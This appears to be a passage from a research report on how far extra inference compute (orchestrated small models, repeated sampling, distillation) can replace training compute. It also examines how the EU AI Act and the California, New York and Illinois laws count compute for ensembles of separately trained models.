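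Conductor provides the closest test of such a fallback. After training it further on changing sets of workers, Nielsen and colleagues gave it only open workers with 27 to 32 billion parameters. It beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% under tight limits on output. That is encouraging for anyone without access to American models, but Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest of the three commercial models in the study, averaging about nine points below GPT-5 when all had their full budgets.

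### An untrained manager for a single small model

Sakana AI trained its orchestrators, but a prompt may be enough. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, had one model manage fresh copies of itself, with no extra training and no other models. The copies share a few files that hold the plan, the notes and the current program:

1. The manager reads the problem and writes a short strategy with three to six tasks.
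2. A worker lists the main difficulty and possible approaches without writing a solution.
3. The manager updates the list and either names the next task or declares the problem solved.
4. A fresh worker carries out that task and saves its program and notes.
5. Where possible, software runs the program on the example tests that come with the problem. If it fails, work continues even if the manager had declared it finished.

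Steps 3 to 5 repeat up to ten times. Gao and colleagues used the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench and ran every system five times. The costs are for one pass through all 100 problems:

| Model | One call | With manager | Cost, one call | Cost, with manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66.8% | 92.4% | $18.95 | $47.82 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 84.2% | 93.0% | $2.73 | $5.76 |
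| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.4% | 92.0% | $3.46 | $15.43 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80.8% | 88.0% | $3.41 | $11.71 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 70.4% | 81.2% | $0.41 | $1.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.4% | – | $61.11 | – |

This comes closer than Fugu to showing that inference compute can replace training compute. With a manager, Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored as well as Fable 5, one of the strongest models of the summer. It was not much cheaper than Fable 5, because it wrote about 15 times as many tokens. Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters but uses only 6 billion for each token, matched Fable 5 at 9% of the cost. Their leads over Fable 5 are not statistically significant when the test treats each problem as one observation, so the result is a tie.

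Unlike the single calls, the manager could check answers against example tests on 73 of the 100 problems. It also helped when Qwen3.8-27B reasoned until it ran out of tokens. The model reached the 128,000-token limit in 150 of 500 single calls, and in one longer run it repeated the same sentence 7,743 times. But cut-off answers explain only a small part of the 25.6-point gain, since raising the limit to 250,000 tokens improved the single-call score by only 3.2 points.

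The tie also depends on repairs to the grader. The original version wrongly rejected programs that read their input in a certain way, and it accepted only one answer to four problems that have several. The first repair raised other systems' scores by up to 12.6 points but left Fable 5's unchanged, because Fable 5 never read input that way. Under the original grader, Flash-Next with a manager and Fable 5 both scored 87.4%, while Qwen3.8-27B with a manager scored 84.4%. The repairs look justified, since the rejected programs worked. They also cast some doubt on Ultra's lead on the full LiveCodeBench, because Sakana AI repaired a related fault before scoring its own systems there but took the workers' scores from a public leaderboard.

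Gao and colleagues didn't compare the manager with repeated sampling that uses the same example tests, or with any other method at an equal number of tokens, so it is unclear how much the planning contributes beyond extra attempts and a way to check them. An earlier version of the method without the example tests still raised MiniMax-M3 from 62% to 69%, so feedback from tests can't be the only cause, although that comparison rests on a single run. Kimi K3 stayed at 86% in the same experiment, and Qwen3.6-35B did worse with a manager than alone when its reasoning mode was off. In one such case, the manager abandoned a correct method for a slower one.

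Fable 5 ran only once per problem in each pass because of its price, so its score with a manager is unknown. Claude Opus 5 was run with a manager in the earlier version without example tests. Its score rose from 88% to 95% in a single run, two points above the best score of any smaller model with a manager.

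## How much training compute inference can replace

Land's solver, Fugu and the small models with a manager show what extra inference compute achieved on particular tests. A general answer needs an exchange rate, which is the number of orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of inference compute that replace one order of magnitude of training compute at equal performance. If a model has a tenth of the training compute, it needs ten times the inference compute per task to do equally well at an exchange rate of 1, and a hundred times at a rate of 2.

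On a chart with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both logarithmic, a curve can join all the combinations that reach the same score. The middle of the curve slopes down to the right because better-trained models need less inference, and the steepness of this part is the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. The curve becomes nearly vertical toward the left, because a model with too little training never reaches the score however long it runs, and nearly flat toward the right, because even the best-trained model has to run at least once. The length of the sloping part, called the span, matters as much as its steepness. If the sloping part covers only one order of magnitude of training compute, a developer can reduce training compute by at most a factor of ten, however good the exchange rate.

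### Board games and the first estimates for language models

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training compute inference compute can replace in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect their own two sides of the board. The players were versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves, and a tree search then explores how the game might continue. Training a larger network or training it for longer uses more training compute, while searching a larger tree before each move uses more inference compute.

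Jones trained about 200 networks and let a selection of them search trees of 1 to 512 positions on a 9 × 9 board. A network trained with ten times more compute could play equally well with about 15 times less search (1.2 orders of magnitude), until the tree had shrunk to a single position. Jones was surprised that the two amounts were so close, having expected inference compute to be much less valuable than training compute. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position.

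Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended Jones's experiment and found that the exchange rate between training and inference compute depends on how well the program plays. For weak programs, saving one order of magnitude of training compute took slightly more than 1.6 orders of magnitude of inference compute, while for strong programs, 1.1 orders of magnitude of inference compute saved 1.6 of training compute. Close to perfect play, inference compute could no longer replace training compute, because the program needed both a good network and a deep search.

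They also estimated spans for other techniques, counting only the part of each curve where the exchange rate was better than 6 to 1:

| Technique | Largest span in training compute | Largest span in inference compute | Effect of larger scale | Where models stood in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the ratio of data to parameters | 1.2 orders | 0.7 orders | none | least training compute |
| Tree search | 1.6 orders | 1.6 orders | span vanishes near perfect performance | mixed |
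| Pruning (removing parameters after training) | about 1 order | about 1 order | span grows slightly | least training compute |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 orders | 6 orders | span grows | least inference compute |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 order | 1.45 orders | none | least inference compute |
| Chain of thought | not estimated | not estimated | unknown | least inference compute |

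Their rule of thumb is that one technique can save about one order of magnitude of training or inference compute in exchange for somewhat more than one order of the other. Combining two techniques can save two or perhaps three orders, but mostly only if they work in different ways. Tree search adds little to repeated sampling, for example, because both call the model many times.

The row for answers that are easy to check has an unusually large span, but each order of magnitude of training compute saved takes more inference compute than in the other rows. Replacing a thousandfold increase in training compute takes a million times the inference compute per task. Villalobos and Atkinson say they have low confidence in this long span. The estimate comes from one set of programming results, and they extrapolated their formula over twice the range of the data. On easier mathematics problems, where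 they had more complete results, extra samples eventually stopped helping.

The last column of the table is out of date. In 2023, developers mostly used as little training compute as possible for a given model quality. Since then they have moved to small models trained on far more data, so a developer could now save training compute by going back to a larger model trained on less data, though running it would take more inference compute. Reasoning models now routinely produce long chains of thought when they answer, so part of the substitution described in the last three rows has already been made.

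### A small model against one fourteen times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared Google's PaLM 2-S* with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters, keeping the total of training and inference compute equal. Both models had trained on the same amount of data, and the test was 500 competition problems from MATH. The larger model answered each problem once, while the smaller one, which needed less compute for training and for each token, could use all the compute it saved on further inference.

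The amount saved per question depends on how many questions there will be. Suppose the small model has N parameters, trains on P tokens and would write Q tokens in its lifetime if it answered each question once. A model with M times the parameters takes M × (6NP + 2NQ) FLOP for training and inference together. If the small model instead uses k times as much inference compute, its total is 6NP + k × 2NQ. The totals are equal when

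k = M + 3 × (P/Q) × (M − 1)

Snell and colleagues tried three values of Q/P, the ratio of tokens written in service to tokens used in training. With M = 14, the formula gives these budgets:

| Tokens written ÷ training tokens | Small model's budget per question, in single answers | The same budget as a multiple of the large model's one answer | Exchange rate at which the two models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
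| 0.16 | 258 | 18 | 1.1 |
| 0.79 | 63 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 22 | 16 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

In the first case, the compute saved in training is divided among few questions, so each gets enough for 258 answers. In the last, it is divided among so many that the small model gets little more inference compute per question than the large one uses. To beat the large model there, the small one would have to make up for its lesser training with that small addition.

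The small model could use its budget either to revise its own earlier answers, after extra training for the purpose, or to search for a solution with a verifier that scored each step. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and chose the best settings for each level. Choosing settings by difficulty was alone enough to match best-of-n with about a quarter of the compute.

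On the easier problems, the small model beat the large one even with the smallest inference budget. On problems of medium difficulty, it won when the budget was generous. On the hardest ones, extra inference helped very little, and the larger model was usually the better use of compute. So within a single set of problems, the inference needed to replace training compute ranged from almost none to more than any budget could provide, depending on whether the small model could already solve a problem some of the time.

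The comparison favors the small model. The large model gave only one answer and had no verifier, and the budget leaves out the compute for estimating how hard each question is. The large model also wasn't the best one for its training compute, because a developer who increased training compute 14-fold would normally add data as well as parameters. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which drawing more candidates beats adding training data only if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough.

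Later results for small models look more dramatic. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model using search and a verifier beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, and that a 7-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 on MATH-500 and AIME. The best search strategy depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. These results compare parameter counts, however, and a 405-to-1 ratio in parameters can correspond to a very different ratio in training compute.

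In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the best model size when training and inference compute are both fixed and the developer plans to sample repeatedly. With 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training compute, a 37-million-parameter model can train on about 115 billion tokens, or about 3,100 per parameter instead of Chinchilla's 20. The inference budget allowed 27 samples from this model but only one from a 901-million-parameter model. On simple reasoning problems, the small model's coverage was 57.9%, compared with 18.4% for the best model chosen by the Chinchilla method. Heavily trained small models did better on all eight tests.

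All these models have fewer than a billion parameters, the tasks are very simple, and the scores measure only coverage. But the result weakens a common argument for ensembles of small models. A developer who plans to sample many times should make the model smaller and train it longer, so the best small model for the job may have taken as much training compute as a larger one.

### An exchange rate from current models

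Most of this evidence predates reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to make good use of long chains of thought. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of how this training trades off against inference, based on OpenAI's charts for o1. On AIME, a hundred times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Matching the first gain would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, so a tenfold increase in this training helped only as much as a roughly threefold increase in inference. Epoch AI treats the figure with caution because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, the charts contain few points, and training methods have improved since. The estimate also covers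 only reinforcement learning, which is one stage of training.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for an overall rate in public data on current models. The work was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose proposed treaty a later section examines. The paper uses test scores and output token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, and training compute estimates from Epoch AI. Its main analysis covers four tests: GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long texts.

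The method has four steps:

1. Group the models by training compute, in bands half an order of magnitude wide, from 10²² to 10²⁷ FLOP.
2. Within each group, sort the results into eight bands by the number of tokens the model wrote.
3. Average the ten best scores in each token band and join the averages into a curve.
4. On GPQA Diamond, read off how many tokens each curve needs to reach a score of 70%.

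Models trained with near 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70%, while those trained with near 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports this as an exchange rate of 1.4 and notes that it agrees with Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb. On the long-text test, models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens to match the score of models trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

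Gains shrank as models used more tokens, and beyond a certain number of tokens the average scores stopped rising or fell. This was true of the models released in every half-year. Newer models scored higher for the same number of tokens, and their scores usually leveled off at a higher number of tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no clear trend. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute generally scored higher. The analysis didn't include repeated sampling, so many attempts combined with a good verifier might still bring further gains.

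A separate comparison avoids some of the problems of mixing many models. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger one took about nine times as much training compute. Artificial Analysis ran both at different levels of reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher on every test at every number of tokens, but the benefit of extra tokens varied widely. For each tenfold increase in tokens, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points as the smaller one on SciCode, a scientific programming test. The smaller model gained more on tau2-bench, which tests customer service agents.

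The larger model tended to gain more on harder tests. The gpt-oss results suggest that inference substitutes worst for training on hard, long tasks, although Ruiloba Portilla at one point concludes that it substitutes best there. If the better-trained model gains more from each extra token, giving both models more tokens widens the gap between them. Each of these slopes comes from only two measurements, at low and high effort, so the exact ratio of 5.15 deserves little weight.

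### Testing the figure of 1.4

The token counts don't match the stated exchange rate. Dividing 1.6 million by 111,300 gives 14.4, which is 1.2 orders of magnitude. A rate of 1.4 orders of magnitude would mean a factor of 25, or about 2.8 million tokens for the smaller models.

A more important problem is that tokens aren't FLOP. A smaller model uses less compute for each token, so counting tokens makes its extra work look more expensive than it is. With 20 training tokens per parameter, training compute is C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Compute per token is 2N, which works out as √(C/30). A model with a tenth of the training compute therefore uses about a third as much compute per token. For the two groups of models:

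| | 10²⁴ FLOP of training | 10²⁵ FLOP of training |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 91 billion | 289 billion |
| FLOP per token | 1.8 × 10¹¹ | 5.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Tokens to reach 70% | 1.6 million | 111,300 |
| Inference compute | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 6.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |

The smaller model uses about 4.5 times as much inference compute, not 14 or 25 times as much, so the exchange rate is about 0.7. Inference would be a better substitute for training at that rate than at 1.4.

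However, the correction depends on how the models are designed. The gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts with 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion active parameters, so the larger one uses only 1.4 times as much compute per token, even though it took nine times as much compute to train. If the models in the two bands differed this little in compute per token, the exchange rate would be about 1.0.

The width of the bands adds further uncertainty. Each band spans half an order of magnitude, so a model in the lower band and one in the upper band could differ in training compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude. The same token counts would then imply a rate, still measured in tokens, of between 0.8 and 2.3 per order of magnitude of training compute. Training compute for most closed models is also an estimate.

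The bands also mix models of different dates, and newer models get better results from the same training compute. If the 10²⁴ band reaches 70% mainly because of recent models while older ones fill the 10²⁵ band, some of the apparent effect of inference comes from better training methods. The token counts, which are totals for a whole run of the test's 198 questions, make this plausible. If each run covered every question once, the larger models wrote about 560 tokens per question, which is a short worked answer, and the smaller ones about 8,100, which looks more like a reasoning model's chain of thought. The comparison may therefore be largely between older models that answer briefly and newer ones trained to reason.

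For the same reason, the curves don't show what happens when one model receives more tokens. The top ten models can differ between token bands, so giving an older model 1.6 million tokens wouldn't necessarily raise its score to 70%. The data support a rate around 1 for this kind of test, in line with the earlier estimates, but not precisely enough to distinguish 0.7 from 1.4.

### When the saving runs out

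An exchange rate compares ratios, but developers pay for amounts. Training the smaller model saves 10²⁵ − 10²⁴ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each run of the test then takes 2.9 × 10¹⁷ − 6.4 × 10¹⁶, or about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, more than with the larger model. Dividing the saving by the extra compute gives the break-even point:

9 × 10²⁴ / 2.3 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 40 million runs

Since each run covers the whole test, the smaller model with more inference and the larger model use the same total compute at about 8 billion questions. With fewer questions, the smaller model uses less. A research group answering a million hard questions would use about 10²¹ FLOP of extra inference compute and save nearly ten thousand times as much in training.

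A popular product would soon use up the compute saved by training a smaller model. The break-even point comes when the larger model would have generated about 4.4 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating around 100 billion tokens a day. At that rate, a service answering questions like those in GPQA would break even in about 44 days. After that, the smaller model would have used more compute in total than the larger one.

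The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. With an exchange rate of 1.4 in tokens, it falls to about 20 million runs. With as few active parameters as the gpt-oss models have, it rises to about 870 million, because each token takes much less compute. But under all these assumptions, substitution takes little compute for a few uses and a lot for mass service. It suits an organization that wants a small number of very good answers, such as a laboratory using its own model for research, better than a company with hundreds of millions of users.

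Instead of comparing two given models, a developer can ask how to divide compute between training and inference from the start. Epoch AI derives a simple rule. Suppose saving β orders of magnitude of training compute takes α orders of extra inference compute. If T is training compute and I is all the inference compute over the model's life, then moving along the curve of equal performance by a step t changes the total to

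10^(−βt) × T + 10^(αt) × I

Total compute is lowest where a small shift between training and inference leaves it unchanged, which requires αI = βT. The best share for training is therefore α/(α + β). At an exchange rate of 1, training and inference should get equal shares. For example, a laboratory that spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could instead use 10 for each, cutting the total from 101 to 20. At a rate of 2, training should get two thirds of the compute.

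The uncertainty in the measured rate makes little difference to the plan, because the rates of 0.7 and 1.4 give training shares of about 41% and 58%. Using ten times more compute for training than for inference would make sense only if the rate were above 10, and the reverse only if it were below 0.1.

The span of the trade, or how many orders of magnitude it covers, limits the savings more than the rate does. Suppose an organization plans to train with 10²⁵ FLOP but use only 10²⁰ for inference over the model's whole life. At a rate of 1, the rule recommends about 3 × 10²² FLOP for each, which would make the total more than 150 times smaller. That requires cutting training compute by two and a half orders of magnitude, more than most single techniques allow. If the trade holds for one order of magnitude, the organization can train with 10²⁴ FLOP and use 10²¹ for inference, which still saves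 about 90% of total compute. Epoch AI accepts that the rule fails when the known techniques run out. The rule also leaves out memory limits, falling hardware prices and the difficulty of predicting demand.

### Training compute hidden by distillation

All of these calculations count only the compute used to train the model itself. For a distilled model, they leave out the compute used for the larger model whose answers it learned from.

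Take a hypothetical student model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens for about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developer then has a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters solve a million problems, writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning for each, and trains the student to imitate the results:

- Training the teacher: 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- Writing the 10 billion tokens of reasoning: 4 × 10²¹ FLOP
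- Training the student on them: 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP

The last step raises the student's own total by less than 0.1%, although it may greatly improve the student's reasoning. That total, about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, leaves out the teacher's training, which took almost 70 times as much. Nobody could have made this student without a teacher of that kind, but adding the teacher's whole training run to the student's total would overstate the student's share, since the teacher has other uses and could teach many students.

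Distillation therefore makes inference look like a better substitute for training than it is. If the 10²⁴ band in Ruiloba Portilla's data contains distilled models, part of their score comes from training runs that the chart lists under other models or omits.

Epoch AI lists distillation as one reason the price of a given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the total price despite a higher price per token. However, heavily distilled models seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the price decline may not carry over to ordinary work. Epoch AI also thinks that models below a certain size probably can't gain strong general abilities as agents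 through any amount of distillation.

A developer can also use inference compute to produce training data for a new model of about the same size, then repeat the process with that model. Inference compute would then contribute to training, but the 6ND formula would exclude most of it. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for this loop exist. Relative to the Chinchilla ratio, models have been getting smaller by about 42% a year, and the cost of running one collection of tests at a given score has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year. But the data can't show whether any laboratory is running such a loop, and the estimated yearly factor for the fall in cost ranges from 27 to about 32,000, depending on how the trends are weighted.

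### Inference budgets on long tasks

A model's performance on exam questions levels off after thousands or tens of thousands of tokens per question. An agent that works on software or mathematics for hours can use millions. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the larger budgets help. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic attempted each task five times under each of two conditions, with no limit on the number of answers submitted. In one condition, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right.

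| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

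The gains on the two programming tests are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. The new limit was less than twice the usual budget, and all six models were still improving on TerminalBench when they reached it. HealthBench is a clearer failure, since more than 600 times as many tokens brought almost no improvement. The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gains differed widely between models. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most tests, so part of the gain is only in coverage.

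Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets. They solved harder tasks and succeeded more reliably on the tasks they could solve, but their token savings were less consistent. On FrontierMath, the scores of the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off sooner than those of later models. The older models had reached the part of the L-shaped curve where more inference no longer makes up for less training.

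AISI found the same pattern in tests of cybersecurity skills. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, its study with the company Irregular, success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so even a small organization can afford a few long attempts.

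AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how a model's time horizon changes with its token budget. The time horizon is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the best models on these tests, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. The number of tokens an agent needed grew roughly as the human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times longer takes five to ten times as many tokens. Tasks that take a person weeks would take billions of tokens.

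The break-even point comes much sooner for long tasks. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs 50 million tokens for a task that one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP completes in 5 million. By the same arithmetic as before, the smaller model uses about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP more per task, which cancels its saving in training compute after about 1.4 million tasks, compared with 8 billion questions. The real number of tasks would be higher because agents reread much of the same text at every step, and software can reuse part of that computation.

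The example also assumes that the smaller model can finish the task at all. AISI tested seven models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of leveling off. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. This nearly sixfold improvement over 18 months was far larger than the gain from using ten times the inference compute. Better data and training methods account for some of it, and neither developer publishes its training compute, so the results don't show how much inference compute would replace a given amount of training compute.

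## Laws that classify models by training compute

A developer's legal duties don't change when its model uses more compute at inference. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all use training compute to decide which developers must assess and report on severe risks. They differ in which compute they count and in what officials can do about a capable model below the threshold.

### The EU's presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP

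The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally enters the lower tier if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Its developer must document it, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", whose developers must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

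The EU AI Act places a model in its upper tier if the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to estimate the total before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold. The developer can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but the upper tier's duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

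The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set and the training compute, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. The Act also lets the Commission adjust the FLOP figure as technology changes.

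The guidelines explain what goes into the total:

| Counts toward training compute | Doesn't need to count |
|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning of the model itself | Evaluations and safety tests |
| Generating training data that isn't public, including samples the developer discards | Generating training data that is publicly accessible |
| Training of any models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Training of a larger model from which this one was distilled |
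| Other computation that contributes to the model's capabilities | Training of reward models, and experiments that only teach the researchers something |

Inference compute can therefore count toward the total, depending on its purpose. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The compute the same model uses to write 100 answers and give a customer the best one is excluded, because only computation before deployment counts under the Act.

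Under the guidelines' exclusion for distillation, the student model in the previous section's example would have a total of about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP and belong in the lower tier, although training its teacher took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the developer published the teacher's solutions, it could also leave out the compute used to generate them.

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if the change is significant, for which the guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the company then has to document only its own changes, though heavier duties follow if the original model was in the upper tier. Adding a router or a set of prompts doesn't train the component models further, so it falls far below this threshold. But the threshold is only indicative, and the test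 is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines don't settle whether putting an unchanged model into an ensemble can count as modifying it.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### California, New York and Illinois at 10²⁶ operations

The three state laws have a threshold ten times higher and leave less to officials' judgment. California's SB 53 came first. New York's governor reportedly threatened to replace the entire text of the state's RAISE Act with California's, and the compromise adopted much of the California text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It draws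 heavily on the other two laws but adds yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Parts of the Illinois law also take effect in January 2027, but the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. A frontier developer is a person or company that trains such a model or starts to. New York's definition of a frontier developer, in the text published by the New York State Senate, also requires that the developer itself used, or intends to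 use, that much computing power. California has the same compute threshold as New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical safety incidents. The reporting deadline is 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. A developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A company that has never trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations has none of these duties, whatever its revenue.

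None of the state definitions covers the inference compute that customers use, because running a model, even many times, doesn't train or modify it. Reinforcement learning does count, and it normally includes having the model generate many attempts. The Illinois text doesn't mention compute for generating other training data, so a developer close to the threshold may not know whether to include it.

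| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Inference compute for customers | not counted | not counted | not counted | not counted |
| Separate models' training | added if the developer combines their weights | no rule for adding it | no rule for adding it | no rule for adding it |
| Ways to cover a model below the threshold | capability test, designation | none | none | none |
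| Effect of revenue above $500 million | none | more duties for frontier developers | more duties for frontier developers | more duties for frontier developers |

Illinois encourages developers to report incidents with foundation models below the threshold but doesn't require it.

### A service that combines ten smaller models

Suppose a firm sells a service that combines ten general-purpose language models, each trained separately with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the service performs as well as a single model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. No experiment described in the earlier sections achieved this across a broad range of tasks, but the example shows how the laws would treat a service that successfully substituted inference for training.

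| | The firm trained all ten models | Other companies trained them |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The firm owes the lower-tier duties for each model | The models' developers owe those duties, and the firm owes whatever the Act requires of AI systems of that kind |
| California | Nobody owes frontier-model duties | Nobody owes frontier-model duties |
| New York | Nobody owes frontier-model duties | Nobody owes frontier-model duties |
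| Illinois | Nobody owes frontier-model duties | Nobody owes frontier-model duties |

The EU column has exceptions. If a developer has clearly excluded use of its model in the EU and the firm uses it there anyway, the firm becomes responsible for that model. A developer that released its model under a free and open-source license is exempt from the documentation duties but still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

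Even if the three states added up the training compute of the firm's ten models, the total would be 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the 10²⁶ threshold. The firm would need 34 such models to cross it. The Illinois definition of a person includes groups acting in concert, so several companies that train one model together may count as one developer, but the definition doesn't combine the compute of separately trained models. The revenue test, by contrast, explicitly combines the revenue of affiliated companies.

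In the EU, adding up the ten models' training compute would put the service at three times the threshold. The more natural reading is that the firm has ten models and one system, because the presumption concerns the training of one model and the Act treats models as parts of larger AI systems. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) notes that there is no common distinction between a model and a system, but it supports this reading by treating calls to other models as part of the system. One argument for adding up the compute is the Commission's general rule that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

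The Commission's power of designation doesn't clearly solve the problem either, because it applies to models, and the service may match the most advanced models when none of its ten components does. The Commission could argue that a component's capabilities include what it can do together with the other nine, but the guidelines don't address this. The standard also moves with the most advanced models, so if those took far more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the firm might escape designation even if its service performs like a 10²⁶ model.

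Small changes to the design can lead to a different result under the guidelines:

| What the firm does with its ten models | Training compute in the EU | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Routes questions among them or has them vote | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for each model | lower |
| Averages their weights into one model | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | upper |
| Joins them as experts in one network, as Ai2 did with FlexOlmo | at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | upper |
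| Trains a new model on their answers, with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, plus any private data generation | lower |

The heavier duties would apply to the joined network but not to the ensemble, even if the two performed about equally well. They could also apply to an averaged model that performed worse than the ensemble.

The result is less certain if the ten models share a starting point, as separately trained experts often do. Suppose the firm trains a general model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and then makes ten specialized versions, using 10²⁴ FLOP for each. Each version still totals 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the guidelines treat everything a developer does after a large pre-training run as further development of the same model. They give no example with several versions in use at once, but if this also applies to parallel versions, the firm has one model with 2 × 10²⁴ + 10 × 10²⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP,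 above the threshold.

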